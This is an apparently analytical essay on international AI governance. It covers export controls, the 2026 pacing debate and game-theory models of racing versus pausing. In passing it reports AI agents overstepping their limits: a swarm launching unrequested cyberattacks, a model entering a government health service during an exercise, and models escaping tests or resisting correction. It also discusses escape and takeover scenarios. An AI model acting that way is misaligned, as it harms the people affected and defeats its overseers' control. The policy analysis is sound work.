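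The benefits of membership proved less secure than they looked, which gives outsiders less reason to join. In March the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Pax Silica promised partners access without any licensing requirement "yet". The Commerce Department's chip rule, released on 16 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore or the Emirates, both of which had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes exceptions for certain American-linked companies in Singapore and preapproved ones in the Emirates. It adds that chip designers based in Israel, another signatory, face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

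The same rule does show how a government could attach conditions to chips that still apply after delivery. Exporters must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a centre later starts providing Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power (equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips), it needs a new licence even for chips it has already installed. A safety club could use similar rules to ask what large customers are training. That would be harder to establish than where a customer has its headquarters, but the club could build on existing export rules.

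Supporters of Pax Silica think that shared industry will hold the group together. Ryan Fedasiuk, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), argues that a country which builds its digital systems on American chips and models will find it expensive to switch for decades. Leicht, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, likes the idea of alliances in which each side has something the other needs, because they should survive changes of government better than appeals to common values. But he worries that Washington is not reliable enough to run one. He cites reports from December 2025 that it had stopped carrying out a technology agreement with Britain to win concessions on unrelated matters. He also points out that the United States is trying to bring home the industries for which it needs its allies, and that those allies may conclude they are useful only for now.

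US partners are already hedging. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reported that the European Union responded by stressing digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology, even as it joined Pax Silica that same week. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that much of the world would probably come to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin.

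Good alternatives to American technology weaken any club built on it, because exclusion then hurts outsiders less. If cheap Chinese models and chips halved the penalty in the 100-country example, from 0.05 to 0.025 per member, joining would be worthwhile for a country only if 100 others were already members, but there are only 99 others.

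## The case that no real agreement is available yet

Norms, bargains and clubs can work only if leading powers are willing to limit their own AI development, and sceptics think none currently is. Some sceptics want their own country to stay ahead, some want to deter rivals by threatening sabotage, and some want to prepare agreements that governments might sign after a disaster. All of them can point to the summer of 2026, when the heads of the leading American AI companies called for a slower pace and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

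### The pacing debate

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

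The signatories said each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge would help much more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei went further on 12 September. In January he had thought a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, as Puel recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (2026). Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for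 sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
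2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

As Kumari explains in *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei accepts that Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China. He therefore also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He wanted any agreement with China to have strong verification, or to be so limited that cheating would not bring an existential military advantage. A ban on certain dangerous uses might be limited enough.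 He thought a limit on the overall rate of progress would be much harder, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

Rival companies responded quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* quotes Elon Musk writing that "Dario is right" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saying the essay pointed "towards the right path forward". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit outside evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers so that companies could coordinate, but Altman saw no need to wait for them.

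Most of these promises concerned inspection. OpenAI's pauses slowed its own work, but no company accepted a lasting limit on its speed. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. Both were also preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars.

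President Trump immediately rejected the idea of an AI slowdown. On 14 September he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and said the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. European governments said halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026).

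Beijing objected mainly to the export controls. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power. Amodei's two requests are consistent from an American point of view, since a bigger lead gives American companies more room to slow down, but they give China little reason to cooperate.

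That same weekend Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI for complex hacking that threatened Chinese infrastructure. Like Trump, he was worried about rivals having AI, and a government with that worry wants to catch up rather than slow down.

### Keeping the lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's reasoning on 8 September, a few days before Amodei's essay. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said (NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). He added that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", including America's large defence budget (The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). Trump likewise said that "whoever wins AI wins".

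A week later a member of Congress suggested that it did not matter who developed superintelligence first. Bessent replied that it made a big difference whether good or bad people held the technology, the Hong Kong news service etnet reported, citing Bloomberg. This is a large part of the disagreement between those who want to race and those who want to slow down. The nationality of a superintelligent system's developer matters a great deal if somebody can control the system, but hardly at all otherwise.

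Bessent's argument depends on his prediction that China will race, and he can make it even if he thinks AI is dangerous. In both versions of the two-state game, a state that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too. Chinese officials can make the same prediction about the United States, with better evidence, since its president has said publicly that he will not slow down.

A US slowdown might also slow China against its wishes, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, partly through distillation, or training one model on another's output. On 8 September US agencies accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, and China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses estimates by two American research groups. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American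 ones by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress calculates that the leading American laboratories' roughly sixteen-to-one advantage in computing power should have produced a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation has closed about half of that gap.

If those figures are roughly right, Chinese progress would slow when American companies had fewer new models to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. American laboratories have recently made distillation harder. Chinese developers who could no longer copy American models would fall further behind, but an American slowdown would also affect them less. Either way, the United States would probably have some months to spare.

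Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more cautious estimate of the computing advantage, nine to one. He argues that this advantage matters more than a few months of research because computing power can increasingly do the work of researchers and other employees. He also considers the risks that China might pool its computing power when American companies could not, that export controls might fail, and that the United States might misjudge its lead and lose it.

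These estimates are rough and support only a limited slowdown, but they weaken the claim that the United States can't risk slowing down at all. They don't show that an agreement is possible. ChinaTalk instead concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without one.

Staying ahead of China is also difficult. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Trump and Amodei share this aim, but that China can respond to tougher measures by restricting rare earths. Trump has also been willing to sell China H200 chips, which Amodei would withhold. However, the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access did part of what Amodei had asked for.

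Even officials who want to keep the US lead in AI see room for narrow cooperation with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped the planned channel for AI incidents would help the two countries agree on the most important risks, such as uncontrolled agents and non-state groups using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Reporter.gr's *Μπέσεντ*. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow development.

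### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that is behind might try to stop the leader instead of overtaking it. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state close to dominating the world through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would try to disable its project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and could bomb the data centres if those failed. Under this theory, a state that expected such a response would not try to dominate.

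Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They thought it already described the great powers' position fairly well, because large data centres are easier to damage than to defend. The idea appeals to sceptics because nobody has to sign a treaty or trust a rival's promise.

The prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of how likely the threat must be to succeed in order to deter a state from racing. A state gets 4 for racing alone and 3 for joint restraint. Suppose its rival has a probability *q* of disabling the project, leaving the state with 0. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *q*), which is less than 3 if *q* is above one quarter. If the state values dominance at 12 instead of 4, *q* has to be above three quarters. A government that believes "whoever wins AI wins" would therefore be hard to deter.

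One problem is that AI development is hard to detect. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. A breakthrough in algorithms might need no new building, and a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its best work or spread it over many sites.

States would also find it hard to decide when to act, because AI improves gradually and no single model clearly marks a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Automated AI research is one possible threshold, but Amodei says it is already beginning across the industry. In its public replies to his essay, Beijing complained about containment and did not threaten to disable anything. A state may cross a rival's limit by accident if the rival never says where it is, but if the rival announces a limit and then ignores a violation, its later threats will be less convincing.

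Critics worry most about escalation. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country, which might retaliate. A government that doubts its rival would take that risk may continue its AI project. Cyberattacks are less provocative, but they may only delay a project, and the victim can repair the damage and improve its defences.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed remedies including clearer rules about escalation, data centres built far from cities, and inspections. These would probably make deterrence safer. But they would also make it depend on something close to a norm, because rivals would need some shared understanding of which projects are intolerable and which responses are proportionate.

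### Preparing for a crisis

Other sceptics expect governments to agree only after something has gone badly wrong. In March, before the pacing debate began, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) made this case in a Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They argue that better summits and clearer principles can't fix the deadlock because too many interests stand in the way.

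The United States has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry that it could regulate at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its training processes and its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). International bodies lack enforcement powers and technical staff, and those that work by consensus tend to produce weak agreements. Companies have far more money than their regulators. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while one estimate put the largest data centre operators' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. Governments and the public often can't agree on basic facts about what AI can do.

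Wilkinson and colleagues examine how governments responded to three earlier crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time. Officials understood how the crisis was spreading, and central banks already had the authority to act. Governments then turned an existing forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III rules, which made banks hold more capital. Poorer countries had little say in these reforms.

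In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the attack helped clarify that states should not target services such as hospitals. They note that UN experts had developed norms for cyberspace by 2015, so the attack can at most have reinforced those norms.

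COVID-19 did far more harm and produced few lasting ways to handle similar threats. More than 7 million people died by the official count, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 million to 36 million. Governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization had no power to enforce its advice. The pandemic agreement that governments later adopted has no binding commitments on equal access to vaccines.

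Wilkinson and colleagues infer from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts the major powers about equally, the relevant experts have authority, and suitable institutions already exist. They therefore want governments to draft modular treaties now, including red lines that would trigger an agreed response if crossed. They also recommend back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, a formal crisis role for national AI safety institutes, and ways to shut down a model in an emergency.

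Their example of a useful draft is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. The United States had led work on a text years before enough governments were ready to adopt it. This shows that drafting early can save time, but a change in politics, not a disaster, made the amendment possible. Another difficulty with drafting AI treaties in advance is that Wilkinson and colleagues would leave enforcement and the sharing of burdens until later, and those are the questions the United States and China are least likely to agree on in a hurry.

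### Do agreements follow disasters?

Chernobyl is probably the best example of a disaster leading quickly to international agreement. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the countries affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects before the accident, which gave negotiators a starting point. But the conventions deal with what happens after an accident and do not limit the reactors that a country may build. The closest equivalent for AI would be a channel for reporting incidents rather than a cap on training.

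Hiroshima is a less encouraging precedent than the banking crisis. Few events have shown the danger of a technology so clearly, and in 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The plan failed, partly because the Americans would not give up their bombs until controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. AI resembles this case more closely, since one country is ahead and its main rival wants to catch up.

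Governments also sometimes act without a disaster, as in 1967, when they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before anyone had stationed one there. A disaster can help, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Wilkinson and colleagues say that a crisis guarantees nothing, and they add climate change to their list of failures. Three chosen cases are also too few to establish which conditions matter most.

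The Hugging Face incident is a small test of their theory. By Amodei's account it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and people could easily dismiss it as one company's failure, so it met few of the conditions for a strong response. Companies promised inspections, and two weeks after his essay the United States and China agreed in principle on an incident channel. That agreement may owe little to the incident or the essay because, according to NDTV, the two governments were already preparing to discuss AI safety.

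A more serious incident might achieve more, but it would have to frighten both governments without leaving either unable to negotiate. It would also have to look like an accident. If an American model shut down Chinese hospitals, officials in Beijing might suspect an attack and decide they needed a more powerful model of their own, much as Hiroshima led Stalin to speed up work on the Soviet bomb.

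## Do states gain more by racing or by holding back?

A frightened government may race harder or slow down, depending on what it thinks each choice is worth. The four views of cooperation differ on what those choices are worth. Advocates of norms mostly see a stag hunt, in which trust may be enough. Those who favour bargains or clubs suspect a prisoner's dilemma, which calls for rewards or penalties. Many sceptics think the prize for winning is too big for trust, rewards or penalties to matter. Formal models help show what a government has to believe for racing or restraint to be its best choice, but they can't settle which view is right.

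### A model of racing and pacing

In a September 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh model two developers who each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. The safety level, which represents things like alignment research and institutions' readiness, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, so a developer at full speed eventually overtakes it. Neither developer faces any risk while the more capable one stays at or below the safety level. Above that level, both face a chance of disaster that stays the same or rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits, whoever caused it.

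Until then, a developer's profits rise by α for each unit of its own progress and fall by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's. When the two advance together, each developer's profits grow by α − β per unit of progress.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the yearly chance of disaster, or hazard, is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Suppose also that *g* is 0.6, that α − β is 0.10, and that the developers start level with each other and with safety. If both race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both pace, advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow by 6 percent. Racing therefore adds 4 percentage points of growth a year but exposes them to the hazard, so both developers do better by pacing if the hazard is above 4 percent. In general, the threshold is (1 − *g*)(α − β).

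Faster safety research lowers the threshold because developers who pace give up less growth. The threshold would be 2 percent if *g* were 0.8 and 7 percent if *g* were 0.3.

### Why a joint gain is not enough

At a hazard of 6 percent, both developers would do better by pacing, but they may still race. When they slow down together, each loses some growth from its own progress but suffers less from its rival's. A developer that slows down alone loses that growth without reducing the harm from its rival's progress. If α is 0.25 and β is 0.15, it loses 10 points of growth a year (0.4 × 25) by slowing to the pace of safety, more than the 6 percent hazard it might avoid. If its rival is level or ahead, slowing down doesn't avoid the hazard, because the rival's model still exposes them both.

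With these numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's three regions are as follows.

| Yearly hazard | What pays | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | Racing together pays more than pacing together | Racing only |
| 4% to 10% | Pacing together pays more, but slowing down alone does not pay | Racing and pacing |
| Above 10% | A leader gains by slowing down, at least briefly, even if its rival races | Pacing only |

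The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α. If the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing from the safety boundary would be worth as much as it is under the growing hazard.

The middle region closely resembles the stag hunt, and fiercer rivalry widens it. If β were 0.24 instead of 0.15, slowing down together would be worthwhile at any hazard above 0.4 percent, because each side would gain almost nothing if both advanced. Slowing down alone would still not be worthwhile at a hazard below 10 percent. Two rivals who mostly want to beat each other therefore give up little by slowing down together, but neither has any more reason to go first.

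Restraint also has to start early enough to benefit the developers. If capability is already ahead of safety, they must pause until safety catches up, and during the pause their profits don't grow and their existing models remain dangerous. With a hazard of 6 percent, and developers who discount future profits by 15 percent a year, both do better by continuing to race if the pause would have to last longer than about 22 months. A self-interested developer may therefore be least willing to pause when capability is furthest ahead of safety.

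In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let each developer hide its progress until it deploys a model. A cheat can then build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the example, pacing survives a delay of up to about four years at a hazard of 6 percent, but only about 11 months at 4.5 percent. At hazards above the upper cutoff, it survives any delay. In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), fast monitoring similarly limits how far rivals go past the point where they should stop. The extension assumes that a hidden model does no harm until its release. That is too optimistic, because the OpenAI model that entered an Australian government health service did so during an internal exercise.

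These results are about firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only in a footnote that they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A state might find restraint easier than these firms do, because the firms lose only profits in a disaster, while a government should also care about its citizens' lives. But in the model, a lead raises profits and never lets one developer put the other out of business, so a government that expects to win outright would find racing more attractive than the model suggests.

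### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel and colleagues set the value of winning the race to superintelligence safely at 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and both states lose *C* if the winning system escapes control. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its system escapes control. A state that pauses is less likely to beat a racing rival, but its system stays under control if it wins.

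Suppose that the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1), and luck plays a small part in who wins. The formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too once *C* is above about 1.6, meaning that the catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If its rival races, it should pause only once *C* is above about 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 both pause. In between, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, and which one the states reach depends on trust.

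The two thresholds are far apart because pausing alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 percent to about 12 percent. The reduction is small because the pause makes the reckless state more likely to win. A smaller prize helps more, lowering the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9 if *W* is 0.7.

The result is different when the race is unequal. If one state would win 95 percent of the time when both behave alike, it should pause however small *C* is, because it will probably win anyway. The other state should race unless *C* is above about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It contradicts the common view that the leader has the most to lose by slowing down, and it is hard to reconcile with the American refusal to do so.

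The result depends heavily on what a pause means. In this model, a state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds a safe superintelligence. This kind of pause is closer to very careful development than to the moratorium in the paper's title. The model also assumes that both states put the same value on *C* and choose only once.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are probably rising. They cite polls, including one from 2025 in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But their examples of official action, such as the Bletchley summit and the first national safety institutes, come from 2023 and 2024. Trump's statements since then suggest that the US government's estimate, at least, has not kept rising.

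### The argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with less mathematics. They identify four assumptions behind the case for racing:

1. AI as able as the best humans in every field is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it, while rivals do not, will be able to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security depends on who gets that power.
4. Some rival is racing or probably will.

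Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant all four and argue that racing is still much more dangerous than its supporters admit. Developers could lose control of a misaligned system, but a government could also misuse a system that obeys it perfectly, or a rival could start a war to prevent one from being completed. Technical safety research alone would not remove the last two dangers, and legislation and public debate take time that a race does not allow. Racing also weakens safety research. A test that shows a model to be dangerous is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. For these reasons they cut the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1.

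They also doubt that a lead would be decisive, so they value racing alone at only 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is technically correct, but only narrowly. A state that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races, while a state that holds back gets 3 and 0 in the same cases. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races.

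They therefore support their case with two further claims. Cooperation brings benefits of its own, such as shared safety research. And a state's choice affects its rival's, because a state that races convinces others that they must race too. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no real rival is certain to.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They add that even the United States has not behaved consistently like a country in a race, since it has loosened its controls on chips. In July 2025, two of the three did not believe that a race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were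 open-weight. These judgements matter a good deal for Bessent's claim that America can't pause because China won't. If China is now willing to pause, an American race could make it unwilling.

### When one side sees a different game

All these results are less hopeful if one government doubts the danger, because one optimist can make both sides race, as in the two-state game. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both developers know the hazard. Suppose instead that A puts it at 2 percent a year and B puts it at 8 percent. A races, and B races too, because its estimate is below the 10 percent that would justify slowing down alone. B can change this outcome only by persuading A or paying A to slow down.

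Payment might work in this case. If each side discounts the future at 15 percent, A believes pacing would cost it about 3.2 times its current yearly profit, while B believes it would gain about 3.4 times its own. If the two start with equal profits, B could compensate A and still come out slightly ahead. If A thought the hazard was 1 percent, it would want about 5.6 times its yearly profit, which is more than B would pay. Disagreement about risk therefore need not rule out a deal, but the more frightened side has to pay, which gives every government a reason to hide how frightened it is.

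Disagreement this large is easy to imagine. Rendall and colleagues point out that officials have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and AI researchers are divided about the risk.

A government can also accept the danger and race anyway because it expects a decisive prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hurt all sides alike. Each side faces that harm whatever it does, so the harm doesn't affect its choice between deploying and waiting, and a worse catastrophe deters nobody. Higher risk even widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy a system they expect to do more harm than good.

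This result differs from that of Roussel and colleagues, for whom a large enough catastrophe always produces a pause, because they assume a state can remove some of the risk by pausing alone. In their model, a lone pause lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points, so a sufficiently bad catastrophe eventually outweighs the prize. If a lone pause doesn't lower the risk at all, no catastrophe is bad enough to outweigh the prize. Two states in that position would still both be better off if neither deployed, but fear of catastrophe alone wouldn't make them hold back.

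Some people who take the danger seriously want to race for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down later and use part of the lead to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan works only if China does not start a preventive war as it falls behind and the US government wants to use its lead for safety. They write that the current administration has shown little concern for alignment. That criticism is fair given the administration's public record, but it applies to one government, not to the idea of keeping a lead in reserve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader also does better in some cases by racing a little further before waiting for its rival.

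Scholars also disagree about how decisive the prize would be. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If so, coming second in the AI race would be unpleasant but survivable, and *W* would be well below 1.

### Experiments with a hidden danger line

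Laboratory experiments suggest that people can cooperate to avoid a catastrophe if they know the threshold that triggers it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten, with instructions that did not mention the climate. Each player could contribute up to 10 chips costing €0.10 each and up to 10 costing €1 each to a common pool. Every chip in the pool earned each player €0.05, but if the pool held fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding, and then contributed once.

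In some groups the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. In others the threshold was uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked the number after everyone had contributed. Each version had ten groups.

| What players did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Chips pledged per group (average) | Chips contributed per group (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
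| Nothing hidden | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| Threshold and size of the loss | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

When the threshold was known, two groups failed, and in each of them one player contributed far less than they had pledged. When the threshold was unknown, most players fell far short of their pledges. Groups set higher targets, promised slightly more, and then gave about half of what they had promised. In 16 of those 20 groups the loss was certain before the wheel turned, and in the other four its probability was at least 80 percent.

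The incentives explain why. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players give 15 chips each, a player who holds back five €1 chips saves €5 but loses more than €15. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it, and the ordinary €0.05 return brings the total to €0.20 for €1. The group gets back €2, so hiding the threshold turns a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

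A little uncertainty is enough to do this. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line between the two games and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. No group avoided the loss when the threshold could be anywhere between 140 and 160, but four in ten groups did when the range was 145 to 155.

Those games had a single round. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave 240 people $40 each and had them play in groups of six over ten rounds. Groups had a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe when they knew the threshold was $120, but a 42 percent chance when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Some groups got an unexpected warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156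 did not help (38 percent). One that narrowed it to $108–$132 raised the chance to 61 percent, though with only ten groups in each version this could be luck. Only two of the ten groups that got the narrower range paid the full $132 that would have made them safe, which was $22 per player, compared with $20 when the threshold was known.

### What the experiments imply for AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, or whether there is a single threshold. Governments agreed at Bletchley that the harm could be catastrophic, but in the experiments, agreement about the size of the loss made no difference. Players needed to know where the threshold was. The developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model know this too, since they can always see the safety level and stop at it. Real developers would have to guess, and each could sincerely claim to be below the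 threshold.

States may cross even a precise red line if they doubt that it marks the real danger. Barrett and Dannenberg think a threshold deters free riders only if they believe it comes from science and not from politics. A state that suspects the danger lies well beyond the agreed line will see little harm in going slightly over it.

The experiments may understate the prospects for cooperation between AI powers, because each of the ten players received only a tenth of the benefit from an extra chip. If two players had faced the same total loss, each would have got back €1 for every €1 spent. Two dominant AI powers therefore have less reason to free ride than a hundred climate negotiators do, which supports the case for bargaining between them.

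In other ways, the games make cooperation look easier than it is for states. Generous players could make up for those who gave little, but one country's caution can't cancel out another's recklessness. No player could win a decisive prize by letting the group fail, as a country racing to build AI might hope to. The players also all knew the same odds, while governments disagree about how risky AI is.

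### What evidence would change a government's mind

Governments would learn very little about the hazard from a record without disasters. If the true rate were 2 percent a year, the chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 82 percent. At 6 percent a year, it would still be about 55 percent. If a government initially thought the two rates equally likely, it would be only 60 percent confident in the lower one after those ten years. Yet whether states gain by pacing in the example above depends on which rate is correct.

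Governments will have to rely on lesser events, such as models escaping from tests or resisting correction, and on whether these become more common as models improve. Such evidence helped persuade Amodei that a slowdown was needed, but it did not persuade Trump. The experiments on warnings suggest that a test might do more if it identified fairly precisely which capability makes a model uncontrollable. Conversely, a method that reliably kept more capable models under control would give a cautious government good reason to speed up.

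A government should lower its estimate of what winning the AI race is worth if followers keep catching up within months, by copying or theft, and raise it if automated research lets the leader pull steadily further ahead. A lead that brought a clear military advantage, such as the ability to find an enemy's missile submarines, would strengthen the case for racing more than any benchmark score would.

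Beliefs about the rival matter most in the middle region, where each side would hold back if the other did. A large secret Chinese training project would justify American fears that China won't hold back, and published, verifiable limits on Chinese developers would weaken those fears. Chinese officials could look for the same kinds of evidence in the United States.

Each government also has to trust whoever supplies the evidence. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the American talk of a race comes from technology companies with an interest in it, and Chinese officials read Amodei's warning as an attempt at containment. The two governments might reduce the need for trust by agreeing on one test and each running it on its own country's leading models. If both found the results alarming, neither would have to rely on the other's claims about the danger. Neither government has publicly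 promised to share its test results with the other.

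## Can cheating be detected and answered in time?

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on the danger and on a limit, each would want to know that the other was complying, and each would have to discover a breach early enough to respond. Past arms agreements show how hard this can be, and an economic model published in November 2026 estimates how much time a government might have.

### Why governments refuse inspections

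Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons because the inspections needed to prove compliance would also show each side where to strike the other. Fear of secret cheating isn't enough to explain the rarity, since an honest government could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors look everywhere, but governments refuse to take that military risk.

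Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the deal. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, some level of inspection would always work, however tempting it was to cheat.

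Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. That office both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam's life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while it was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

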